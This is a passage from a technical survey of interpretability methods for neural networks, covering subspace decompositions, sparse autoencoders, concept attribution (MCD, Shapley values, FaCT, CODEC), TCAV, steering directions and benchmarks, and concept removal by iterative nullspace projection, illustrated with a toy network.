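|---|---|
| Random rotation | 0.21 |
| Principal components, better of two orderings | 0.38 |
| Clusters of sparse autoencoder features | 0.56 |
| Neighbour distance minimisation | 0.71 |

The averages cover five pieces of information, each scored in three ways. The new method scored lower than the autoencoder features on the unadjusted effects for the name of a sentence's subject (0.50 versus 0.74). Huang and Hahn report results from the settings that scored best on these tests, which probably makes the method's average somewhat optimistic.

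They then gave a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, texts that contradict what it learned in training, such as a claim that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. When asked which prize the person had won, the model gave the text's answer about 60% of the time. Replacing its activations in a 256-dimensional subspace with those for a made-up person, about whom it had learned nothing, raised this to 100%. When the made-up name appeared only in the false claim, replacing the activations in the same subspace had no effect. A different subspace, with 64 dimensions, showed the opposite pattern, so the two seem to be part of separate routes to an answer.

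The method cannot isolate very small subspaces, because the starting blocks have at least 32 dimensions. It also assumes that meaningful subspaces are perpendicular, which would explain some of the blocks that Huang and Hahn could not interpret.

### Sparse autoencoders and the days of the week

A split into perpendicular subspaces also cannot separate features that share a subspace, such as the five features that share a plane in the pentagon described earlier. A sparse autoencoder can look for all five.

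A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to copy activations through a layer in which few numbers are non-zero. For an activation x, it computes

u = ReLU(Wx + b), x ≈ u1·v1 + u2·v2 + … + uK·vK.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vectors v1 to vK are learned directions, and u gives the strength of each. K is usually much larger than the number of dimensions in the activation. Training keeps most strengths at zero, either by penalising their sum or by zeroing all but the k largest.

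An autoencoder can split a multidimensional concept across many separate directions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to search for features that cannot be reduced to one-dimensional ones. They found circular representations of the days of the week and months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

A circle suits the days of the week because the week repeats, whereas a line would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends. If Monday is at angle 0 and each day adds a seventh of a turn, moving four days forward is a rotation by four sevenths of a turn. Starting from Friday, which is at four sevenths, this rotation ends at eight sevenths, the same angle as one seventh, which is Tuesday. Engels and colleagues report that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for such sums, and that the circles also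 represent time as continuous.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) challenges the idea that weekday activations form a continuous ring. In ordinary text, these activations also fall between the seven points for the days. This could mean that they move around the ring, or that the preceding text shifts the representations of all seven days. To distinguish these explanations, the study collected 49,678 excerpts from web pages that end with a weekday, and used 16,879 of them to estimate the subspace. It then replaced the final word of each excerpt with every weekday in turn, to show where all seven days lie after the same preceding text. The dispute is only about the space between the days. They need two dimensions either way, because seven points on a circle span a plane even if a network never uses the arcs between them.

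### A class score as a sum of terms

Once researchers have a set of subspaces, they can calculate how much each contributes to an output. This is simplest at the last layer of an image classifier, where the remaining computation is often linear. The network averages its vectors over all locations to get a vector φ and computes the score for a class as w·φ + b, where w is a vector of weights and b is a constant.

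Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, find subspaces at this layer by sparse subspace clustering. They then add one more subspace, the complement of all the others. If the axes of these subspaces together form a basis of the whole space, φ splits in exactly one way into a part from each:

φ = φ1 + φ2 + … + φn + φ⊥.

Here φ⊥ is the part in the complement. Taking the weighted sum of both sides gives

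score − b = w·φ = w·φ1 + w·φ2 + … + w·φn + w·φ⊥.

Each term is one subspace's share of the score, and the shares add up to the score minus the constant b. This completeness relation is exact and requires no retraining. It also holds at each location before averaging, so researchers can map where in the image a share comes from.

Vielhaben and colleagues assume that the subspaces are pairwise disjoint, but the basis condition is stricter than this, and disjointness alone would not make the split unique. For example, the lines along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) meet only at the origin, but the vector (1, 1) can be split into the first two directions or assigned entirely to the third.

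The subspaces do not have to be perpendicular, but if they aren't, the share of each depends on which others are chosen. For example, if φ = (3, 1) and w = (1, 1), the score without b is 4. If the subspaces are the lines along (1, 0) and (0, 1), the parts are (3, 0) and (0, 1), with shares 3 and 1. If the second line instead runs along (1, 1), the parts are (2, 0) and (1, 1), with shares 2 and 2. The first line's share falls from 3 to 2, even though that line hasn't changed.

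In one example, a version of the classifier ResNet50 recognised a police van. The subspaces seemed to correspond to windows together with livery (the van's painted markings), livery alone, blue lights, buildings and tyres. The first two contributed most to the score, and the complement, which mainly covered the background, was the only part that lowered it.

Vielhaben and colleagues also define a completeness score for a set of subspaces,

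η = 1 − |w⊥|²/|w|²,

where w⊥ is the part of the weight vector in the complement. They kept adding subspaces until η reached 0.5. This score depends only on the weights, so it doesn't reflect how much the activations vary in each subspace.

To test whether the shares are meaningful, they removed image regions in order of their concepts' shares, filled the gaps from the surroundings, and measured how fast accuracy fell across ten classes. With the methods that required subspaces to be perpendicular, accuracy stopped falling after the first concept, which suggests that these methods found only one relevant concept. Among the other methods, accuracy fell fastest with sparse subspace clustering. This tests whether a method finds image regions that matter, but many different divisions of the activation could highlight the same regions.

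### Choosing subspaces by their relevance

MCD finds its subspaces before it looks at the output, so some of them may hardly affect it. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, instead choose subspaces for their relevance to the output, and can do so at earlier layers. For an activation a and a subspace with perpendicular unit axes in the columns of Uk, they define relevance as

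Rk = (Ukᵀa)·(Ukᵀg).

The vector g describes how the output responds to each coordinate of the activation. It can come from derivatives or from other methods that trace an output back to earlier layers. If the output is linear, g is the weight vector w, and Rk equals the MCD share when the subspaces are perpendicular. If the subspaces are perpendicular and fill the space, the matrices UkUkᵀ add up to the identity, so the relevances add up to a·g whichever such subspaces are chosen.

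Principal relevant component analysis finds the single subspace with the highest average relevance. Its axes are given in closed form by the leading eigenvectors of the average of agᵀ + gaᵀ. If g equals a, the method reduces to principal component analysis without centring.

Disentangled relevant subspace analysis finds several subspaces at once. Its objective gives extra weight to examples where a subspace has especially high relevance, which encourages the subspaces to specialise. It also favours spreading relevance evenly across the subspaces, so that no single one has nearly all of it. The objective has no closed-form solution, so the method starts from random perpendicular axes and improves them step by step. For a basketball image given to VGG16, it produced four subspaces that highlighted the court, the outfits, the faces and the ball.

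For the tests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Chormai and colleagues used 50 classes, with 500 images per class and 20 locations per image. They removed patches from new images, starting with the ones each explanation ranked highest, and measured the area under the curve of the class score, which is smaller when the score falls faster. The table shows the results for one version of VGG16 with four subspaces.

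| Subspaces | Area (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| No division | 5.97 |
| Random | 4.07 |
| Neurons grouped by labelled concepts | 3.36 |
| Same method with g replaced by a | 3.20 |
| Disentangled relevant subspace analysis | 2.81 |

Random subspaces account for 1.90 of the 3.16-point improvement over no division, so much of the gain comes from splitting the activation at all. Using the network's response improves the score further, from 3.20 to 2.81. In a newer network, NFNet-F0, the versions with and without the network's response both scored 1.96.

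### Shapley values

When the output is not a simple sum, a concept's contribution can depend on which others are already present. Suppose two concepts carry the same information, and either one alone recovers 80% of a network's performance. Whichever is added first contributes 80 percentage points, and the other contributes nothing.

The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, averages over every order in which one could add the concepts. In this example, each concept comes first half the time, so each gets 40 points. ConceptSHAP, introduced in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), applies this to a completeness score η, which says how well a set of concepts accounts for the network's predictions. With m concepts, the importance of concept i is

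si = average over all m! orders of [η(concepts before i, plus i) − η(concepts before i)].

The importances add up to the score of the full set. They are the only ones that satisfy four axioms, which include this property and additivity. Under additivity, combining two scores with fixed weights combines their importances with the same weights. The importances are unique only for a given set of concepts and a given score η, so replacing one concept with two overlapping ones, or defining η differently, changes the result. If η is the sum of the MCD shares of the concepts present, the order in which concepts are added does not matter, and each concept's Shapley value is its MCD share.

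The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of concepts, because m concepts have 2^m subsets, or more than a million for 20 concepts. *Instance-wise or Class-wise?* (2021) notes that approximations make the calculation practical but can slightly violate the properties that justify Shapley values. It also criticises ConceptSHAP for explaining whole classes while neglecting the structure of individual inputs.

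### FaCT: building the shares into the network

Instead of approximating the shares of a non-linear network, one can build a network whose outputs come with an exact division. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, do this for image classifiers with two components. One is a B-cos network, whose layers have no constant terms and can each be written as

output = W(x)·x,

where the matrix W(x) depends on the input x. A unit in such a layer computes a weighted sum with weights of total length 1, and multiplies it by a power of the cosine of the angle between the weights and the input. A chain of these layers has the same form, with the matrices multiplied together.

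The other component is a sparse autoencoder placed inside the network. Later layers receive only its reconstruction, so the output depends only on the concept strengths. The score of a class is then exactly a sum over concepts, each contributing its strength times the weight that the later layers give it for that input. In one image, a concept for the colour yellow contributed 4.3% of the score for "school bus". The encoder also has no constant terms, so each concept's strength can also be traced back to individual pixels.

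Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested three architectures on ImageNet, with 8,192 or 16,384 concepts at each chosen layer. Accuracy fell by less than 3% compared with B-cos networks without autoencoders. To measure whether a concept responds to similar things in different images, they compared the highlighted regions using features from another vision network, DINOv2, and subtracted the score of a random concept. FaCT's concepts scored 0.37 on average, compared with 0.09 for single channels of a B-cos network. The 38 volunteers in a user study also found FaCT's concepts much easier to interpret than the channels.

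Deleting concepts in order of their contributions lowered both the class score and accuracy faster than deleting them in the order given by earlier measures of importance. At one early layer, accuracy fell sharply after a few deletions because a small set of concepts contributed to every decision. Ordering by contribution still worked better than the other measures when the researchers protected this set from deletion.

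The shares are exact for FaCT, but FaCT is a different network from the one it replaces, so they don't explain how an ordinary classifier works. An exact share also may not match the effect of removing the concept, because the effective weights depend on the input. For example, a B-cos unit with weights (1, 0) might multiply its weighted sum by the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights. For the input (3, 4), the weighted sum is 3 and the cosine is 3/5, so the output is 1.8. The first coordinate's share is 1.8 and the second's is 0, but setting the second coordinate to 0 raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3.

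### CODEC: decomposing contributions instead of activations

FaCT trains its autoencoder on activations and calculates contributions afterwards. CODEC, the method introduced in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026), first calculates how much each neuron contributes to the output and then looks for patterns in those contributions. A very active neuron can contribute nothing or even lower the score.

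They applied CODEC to ResNet-50 and the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. The method has four steps:

1. For each image, take the highest class score as the output to explain.
2. Calculate every neuron's contribution with Integrated Gradients, which adds up the output's response as activations grow from a baseline to their actual values. The contributions add up to the change in the output.
3. Sum the contributions over all locations, which gives one number for each channel (a set of neurons that look for the same pattern in different places).
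4. Train a sparse autoencoder on these numbers. Each of its directions, called a mode, is a group of channels that tend to contribute together.

The standard version had three times as many modes as channels. Averaged over layers, the modes explained 85% of the variance in contributions, about the same as the 84% for an autoencoder trained on activations. At every layer, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were. In early layers, the same channels tended to make both large positive and large negative contributions, but less so in later layers.

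Although training used no class labels, the modes from contributions corresponded more closely to classes than those from activations, especially in the middle layers. Melander and colleagues then used the labels to find the modes that best matched each class. For "black widow", removing the 2% of channels that mattered most in the two best modes greatly reduced accuracy on that class but left accuracy on other classes largely unchanged. When they kept only those channels, the network could still recognise the target class but not the others. Across all 1,000 classes, these effects required fewer channels with modes from contributions than with modes from activations.

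These tests give better evidence of what the network uses than a division whose parts add up to the output, because they change the network and measure the result. But they remove whole channels, which may also carry other information. Removing channels was less effective in a vision transformer than in ResNet-50, though contributions still worked better than activations. The modes also do not divide the output completely, because the analysis uses only positive contributions and the autoencoder reproduces them only approximately.

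### The toy network

For c = +1, the toy network has activation h = (1, 1, 0), output weights w = (1, 0, 2) and output z = 1. Its output is linear and has no constant term, so the MCD shares add up to exactly 1 for any valid division of the space.

| Directions that divide the space | Shares | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| h1, h2, h3 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| h1, (0, 1, 1)/√2, (0, 1, −1)/√2 | 1, +1, −1 | 1 |
| h1, (0, 1, 50), h3 | 1, +100, −100 | 1 |
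| (1, 1, 0)/√2 and its complement | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Most relevant direction and its complement | 2.08, −1.08 | 1 |

The first two rows both use perpendicular axes and give h1 the same share, but they treat the unread copy, h2, differently. The second row splits (0, 1, 0) into (0, ½, ½) and (0, ½, −½). The output gives h3 a weight of 2, so these parts contribute +1 and −1, even though h3 is always 0 in the network. If the directions don't have to be perpendicular, such cancelling shares can be arbitrarily large, as the third row shows. There is therefore more than one way to divide a decision completely, and a large share doesn't have to correspond to anything the network does.

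A search for structure in the activations would find the line in the fourth row, as the label-based estimators did. This line is credited with the entire output, even though it includes the unread copy.

The last row uses principal relevant component analysis on the activation for c = +1, with g = w. The most relevant direction is roughly (0.71, 0.44, 0.55), which mixes all three coordinates. Its relevance is more than twice the whole output because the method maximises this direction's share, and the complement's share cancels the excess.

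The MCD completeness score is also misleading here. It is 0.2 for h1 alone but 0.8 for h3 alone, because h3 has the larger weight. Shapley values depend on the score they divide. If that score measures how well someone could predict z from the values of the chosen coordinates, h1 and h2 are interchangeable and get equal shares. If it measures the network's output with all other coordinates set to 0, h1 gets everything.

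Grouping directions removes some of the ambiguity. If h2 and h3 form a single two-dimensional subspace, its share is 0 whichever axes describe it, because the +1 and −1 cancel. But the shares still depend on which directions are grouped. Grouping h1 with (0, 1, 1)/√2 instead gives that plane a share of 2 and the remaining direction a share of −1.

With a baseline of zero, CODEC's first stage gives contributions of (1, 0, 0) for c = +1 and (−1, 0, 0) for c = −1, so it correctly picks out h1. This works because it divides the output among the coordinates, which happen to be the right axes for this network. The channels of ResNet-50 are natural axes for the same reason as the neurons of a feedforward block. But the residual stream of a transformer has no privileged basis, so anyone who divides an output there has to justify the choice of axes another way.

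## Derivatives and steering along a concept direction

Researchers can also measure a concept's effect by moving the activation along one concept direction and measuring how the output responds, which doesn't require dividing the whole output. A derivative measures the response to a very small move. Steering means adding a larger multiple of the direction to the activation while the network runs.

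### TCAV

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) for image classifiers. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a classifier's score for "zebra" depends on stripes. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and record their activations at one layer.
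2. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. Its weight vector, scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector v.
3. For each zebra picture, compute S = ∇f(h)·v. Here f(h) is the zebra score as a function of the activation h, and the gradient ∇f(h) lists how fast the score changes with each coordinate of h. S is the rate at which the score rises as the activation moves along v.
4. Report the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive:

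TCAV score = (zebra pictures with S > 0) / (all zebra pictures).

The score depends only on the sign of S, not its size. If S is 5 on every zebra picture for one concept and 0.0001 for another, both concepts score 1. If S is 0.001 on 99 pictures and −10 on one, the score is 0.99, although the average derivative is negative. If the layers after the chosen one are linear, S is the same for every picture, so the score can only be 0 or 1. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) instead averages S over the pictures that the network assigns to the class.

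Using random pictures instead of striped ones also produces a vector with a TCAV score. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues train the classifier many times, typically 500, with different random pictures. They use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value they expect if the direction has no consistent relation to the class. At one layer, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test. Passing the test shows that the effect tends consistently toward one sign, but the tendency may be weak. For example, if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, an average of 0.53 over 500 runs is significant.

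Kim and colleagues also tested the method on a task where they could check the answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written on them, and varied how often the captions were correct. To find out whether each network relied on the picture or the caption, they measured its accuracy on pictures without captions. The networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture, while for cucumbers the cue depended on the network, and the TCAV scores closely matched these results. Fifty people tried to judge which cue mattered more from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that affect the class score most. They were right only 52% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

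Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, object that a TCAV score gives little information about how a concept and a class are related. If a network diagnoses flu, a high score for fever does not show whether it diagnoses flu in every patient with a fever, or only in patients with a fever. They add that concepts can combine non-linearly, as when a class requires exactly one of two concepts. Suppose the output is a + b − 2ab, where a and b are each 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The output is then 1 when exactly one concept is present and 0 otherwise. Its derivative along a is 1 − 2b, which is +1 for class examples that contain a and −1 for those that contain b. If both kinds are equally common, a has a TCAV score of 0.5 and fails the significance test, even though the class depends on it.

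### Reading directions and writing directions

A concept activation vector comes from a classifier, so it is a filter, a direction for reading a concept from the network's activations. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) calls this a decoding direction, and calls the pattern along which the network represents the concept an encoding direction. A decoding direction must recover one concept's strength while ignoring the others, so it also depends on the other concepts' encoding directions.

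For example, suppose two concepts have encoding directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) and strengths a and b. The activation (h1, h2) is then (a + b, b). The decoding direction for the first concept is (1, −1), because (a + b) − b = a. If the class score is h1 + 2·h2, it equals a + 3b, so increasing a raises it. But the derivative along (1, −1) is 1 − 2 = −1. TCAV would therefore give the first concept a score of 0, even with a perfect classifier, wrongly suggesting that the concept counts against the class. The derivative along the encoding direction (1, 0) is 1, which correctly matches the effect of increasing a.

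Doumanoglou and colleagues note that many studies use decoding directions where encoding directions would fit better. The mean difference is a good estimate of the encoding direction only if the other concepts are equally strong in both classes on average. If striped things are outdoors more often than unstriped things, the mean difference for stripes also contains some of the direction for "outdoors".

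*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) shows how the two kinds of direction are related at the last step of a language model. The model has a final state λ and a vector γ(y) for each word y, and the probability of y is proportional to e^(λ·γ(y)). The log odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). Suppose this difference, the one between "woman" and "man", and all similar ones are positive multiples of a single vector γ̄. Then γ̄ can be used to read gender from the final state for every such pair.

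Steering gender requires adding a different vector, λ̄, to the final state. This vector should raise the log odds of "queen" against "king", so λ̄·γ̄ must be positive. It should not affect any concept that can vary independently of gender, such as whether the next word is English or French, so it must be perpendicular to the reading directions of all those concepts. For example, if the reading directions for gender and language are (1, 0) and (1, 1), adding (1, 0) raises the log odds for both, while adding (1, −1) raises them only for gender.

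The directions for reading and steering would be the same if freely varying concepts had perpendicular reading directions. Park and colleagues make them perpendicular by replacing the usual condition for vectors x and y, x·y = 0, with xᵀMy = 0. They choose the matrix M so that the reading directions of any two freely varying concepts meet this condition, and call the result a causal inner product. Multiplying the reading direction γ̄ by M then gives the steering direction, Mγ̄. In the example, M can have the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), which turns (1, 0) into (1, −1).

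Calculating M this way would take thousands of known concepts, so Park and colleagues add an assumption. If someone draws a word at random from the vocabulary, knowing the value of one concept should say almost nothing about the value of another that varies freely. This narrows M down to a family of matrices. From this family they choose the inverse covariance of the word vectors, so that

λ̄ = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄,

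though they have no principle that favours this choice over the rest of the family.

They tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. For all but one, the word pairs shared a direction. When they added the steering direction for gender to contexts such as "Long live the", the log odds of "queen" against "king" rose, while those of "King" against "king" stayed the same. This supports the choice of M, because a poor choice would have changed capitalisation too. They also found that most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under their inner product, but this is weaker evidence, because *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that such orthogonality occurs practically everywhere, even where it should not.

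The method covers only binary concepts that a pair of single tokens can express, as *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out. It also does not cover intermediate layers, where researchers usually steer.

### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

At an intermediate layer, the effect of a push depends on how all the later layers transform it. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, split this effect into three factors. They measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability of the tokens associated with it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. This total is r·p, where p is the vector of all token probabilities and r is a vector with a 1 for each associated token and a 0 for every other token.

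A small push v changes the logits by approximately Δz = Jv, where J is the Jacobian, a table of the derivatives of every logit with respect to every coordinate of the activation. The next step is the derivative of the softmax. Raising token i's own logit changes its probability at the rate pi(1 − pi), and raising the logit of another token j changes it at the rate −pi·pj. Adding up these effects gives

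Δpi ≈ pi·(Δzi − m), where m = p1·Δz1 + p2·Δz2 + … is the average change in the logits, weighted by probability.

A token therefore becomes more likely only if its logit rises by more than this average. Summing over the concept's tokens gives the average of ri·Δzi minus the average of ri times the average of Δzi. This is the covariance between r and Δz, with each token weighted by its probability. A covariance equals the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

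change in expression ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv).

The first factor is capacity, which measures how much the push changes the logits relative to each other. The second is responsiveness, which equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is the total probability of the concept's tokens. It is 0.5 when P is 0.5 but only 0.03 when P is 0.001 or 0.999. The third is alignment, which measures whether the push favours the concept's tokens over others, on a scale from −1 to 1.

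Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first expresses the concept. A push changes their logits by 0.2, 0 and −0.1. Capacity is 0.125, responsiveness is 0.5 and alignment is 0.96, so the predicted change in the first token's probability is their product, 0.060. The exact change is 0.059.

Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. For each concept, they had another model write texts that expressed it and neutral texts. They used both sets to compute mean differences and train linear probes at five depths.

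Capacity was concentrated in few directions. The median effective number of directions was 23 for Qwen, 25 for Gemma, 30 for Mistral and 47 for Llama, or about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. This number would be 10 if the model were equally sensitive along 10 perpendicular directions and insensitive along the rest. Actual sensitivity tails off gradually, so directions outside the main group can still have some effect. The sensitive directions vary with the context. Mean differences had 90% more capacity than random directions, and probes had 38% more.

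One test of responsiveness measured which tokens gained probability under steering that did not make the text much less fluent. About 94.5% of the gain went to tokens that were already in the top 2.5% before steering. Random directions gave similar results, so the context seems to limit which tokens gain probability. That limit still leaves many options, because 2.5% of Llama's vocabulary is about 3,200 tokens.

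The best direction for promoting a concept also depended on the context. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. When Shafran and Geva used the best direction from one context in another, it kept less than 10% of its alignment in early layers and at most 40% in later ones.

The estimated effect of steering also depends on the position in the text. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", capacity is highest at the final position. But a direction for "green" has an alignment of only 0.14 there, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word "green". Steering along this direction at the earlier word has an estimated effect 3.2 times as large as at the final position.

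They then steered with mean differences on 16,000 passages of web text and compared cases in the top and bottom quarter for each factor. Low capacity alone reduced the effect on the concept by 84%, and low responsiveness alone reduced it by 95%. With low alignment, steering could suppress the concept it was supposed to promote. The formula predicts all of this for very small pushes, and the experiment showed that the same pattern holds for larger ones.

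Shafran and Geva trained probes restricted to the span of the 128 directions with the highest average capacity. These "causal probes" steered better than ordinary probes in all four models, with median improvements of 118% for Gemma, 57% for Qwen, 23% for Mistral and 17% for Llama. Median concept-detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Much of what an ordinary probe learns therefore helps with detection but not with steering. However, the causal probes often did no better than the simple mean difference.

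### Steering as a dose-response experiment

Steering replaces the activation h with h + αv, where v is the concept direction and α is the strength. Testing only one value of α is not very informative, and the experiment needs controls.

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B-it, a small language model, for output in the data format JSON, and it always wrapped the answer in code-block markers. They took the difference between the output matrix's vectors for an opening brace and for the marker, and added it to the activations in layers 20 to 25. The markers appeared in every answer at strengths below 2.5 and in none above 3.5. The derivative at zero strength would not have revealed this threshold. If a model always picks the most likely token, its text changes only when a different token becomes the most likely.

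A large push in any direction can change the output, so researchers compare the concept direction with random directions of the same length. In this case, none of 100 random directions removed the markers, nor did any of 10 directions built from irrelevant token pairs. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used a similar control when steering models towards correct answers. In Qwen2-7B, a random direction lowered accuracy on 617 questions by 0.8 percentage points, which is consistent with no effect.

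Researchers also score whether the steered text is fluent and still answers the request, because strong steering can push activations outside their normal range and make the text incoherent. Without this check, a model that only repeats "bridge" would get the top score for mentioning bridges. Researchers should also choose the steering strength on one set of prompts and measure the effect on another, since trying many strengths and reporting the best one exaggerates the effect.

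### Does the best detector steer best?

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared many methods on both tasks, using two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer and 144 training examples per concept. For detection, it scored how well each method ranks texts with the concept above texts without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

For steering, they gave the models ten instructions per concept and tried 14 strengths, choosing the best on half of the instructions and testing it on the other half. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 0 if any of them is 0. Averages over the four layers were:

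| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its detection score | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The mean difference and the linear probe detect concepts almost equally well, but the mean difference's steering score is more than twice the probe's. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detect a concept greatly improves detection but makes steering slightly worse. Prompting steers better than any direction, so a low steering score for a direction does not mean that the model cannot express the concept.

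Later work shows that some of the low scores reflect how Wu and colleagues chose their directions. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) selects autoencoder features by their effect on the output and nearly triples their steering scores. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a score of 0.867 on Gemma-2-2B for a trained shift of the activations, compared with 0.914 for retraining the model with small, low-rank changes to its weights. Adding a vector can therefore work well if researchers choose it for its effect on the output.

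AxBench lets each method use its own best strength, so one method might score higher partly because it disturbs the model in a different way. Sadeghi and Becker instead compare directions at an equal side effect, which they measure as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence that steering causes on neutral sentences. They tested a range of directions between their version of LDA and the mean difference, for truthfulness and sentiment, at ten depths in three models. In 59 of the 60 combinations, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for detection was. For sentiment, a direction between the two ends steered 27 to 56% more strongly than the mean difference itself, although this advantage shrank or disappeared when they used the same kind of text for both tasks.

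Sadeghi and Becker also steered models towards answering "I don't know" to factual questions. Steering raised the rate of "I don't know" by 18 to 44 percentage points when a model's wrong answer changed on resampling, but by only 2 to 5 points when the model kept repeating the same wrong answer. This fits the idea of responsiveness, because a model that varies its answers probably already gives "I don't know" some probability.

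A direction that detects a concept perfectly can still fail to steer the model as intended. Galeone and colleagues asked Gemma 2-2B-it about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly. The mean difference in activations also separated them perfectly, but adding it to the activations made the model invent answers more often. The cosine similarity between the mean difference and a direction that promotes refusals was only −0.06, close to the value expected by chance in 2,304 dimensions.

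Galeone and colleagues show that this angle does not predict whether a concept can be steered. In the JSON example, the mean difference was also nearly perpendicular to the direction that removed the markers, even though steering worked perfectly. Many directions can detect the same concept, so the angle depends on which one the researchers pick.

### The toy network

In the toy network, z = h1 + 2·h3, so the gradient of z is (1, 0, 2) for every input. The table shows the derivative of z along four directions of length 1, and how far the activation moves along each when c switches from −1 to +1.

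| Direction | Derivative of z | TCAV score for "are" | Distance moved | Derivative × distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| h2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| h3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean difference, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 0.71 | 1 | 2.83 | 2 |

The derivative correctly shows that the output does not depend on h2, which probes could not distinguish from h1. But the derivative is largest along h3, which never carries the concept, so a large derivative along a direction does not show that the network uses the concept through that direction. The last column multiplies the derivative by how far the concept moves the activation, which reduces the value for h3 to 0. This product still attributes the whole effect to the mean difference, as MCD did when it divided the output.

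Splitting the effect into responsiveness, capacity and alignment does not solve the problem. When c = +1, the probability of "are" is 0.73 and responsiveness is 0.44. Capacity is 0.44 along h1, 0 along h2 and 0.89 along h3. Alignment is 1 for both h1 and h3, so the predicted effect of a push is twice as large along h3 as along h1. This prediction is correct for steering but not for the network's normal operation.

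Two directions that both detect a concept perfectly can also have opposite effects when used for steering. Because h3 is always 0, (½, ½, 5) and (½, ½, −5) both recover c without error. When they are scaled to length 1, the derivative is 2.08 along the first and −1.88 along the second, so steering with the second towards "plural" makes "are" less likely.

The random-direction control can also be misleading. Pushing the activation by 1 in a random direction changes z by an average of 1.12 in absolute value, while the same push along the mean difference changes it by 0.71. About 68% of random directions have a larger effect than the mean difference direction, even though all the information about c lies along the mean difference.

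## Removing a concept from the activations

Researchers can delete a concept from a network's activations and measure how the network behaves without it. If the network needs the concept for a task, its performance should fall. If performance stays the same, the network probably wasn't using the concept at the point where it was deleted. But performance can also fall because the deletion removed something else the task needs, or stay the same because traces of the concept remain or later layers can get the same information elsewhere.

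### Iterative nullspace projection

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested which linguistic properties BERT uses to predict words. They deleted each property with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which has three steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Project every activation onto the probe's nullspace, the set of directions to which the probe gives no weight. The probe's scores are then the same for every input.
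3. Train a new probe on the projected activations and repeat, until a new probe is at most one percentage point better than guessing the most common label.

One round of removal is rarely enough, because a new probe can often still detect the concept in what remains, as with the gender subspaces in BERT. Many rounds can remove a large part of the activation, so Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions as a control.

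They applied this to BERT's last layer, which has 768 dimensions. The words to be predicted were visible in the input, so the intact network got 94% of them right. All values in the table are percentages except the number of directions.

| Property | Guessing | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy after deletion | Word accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
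| Part of speech, 45 tags | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

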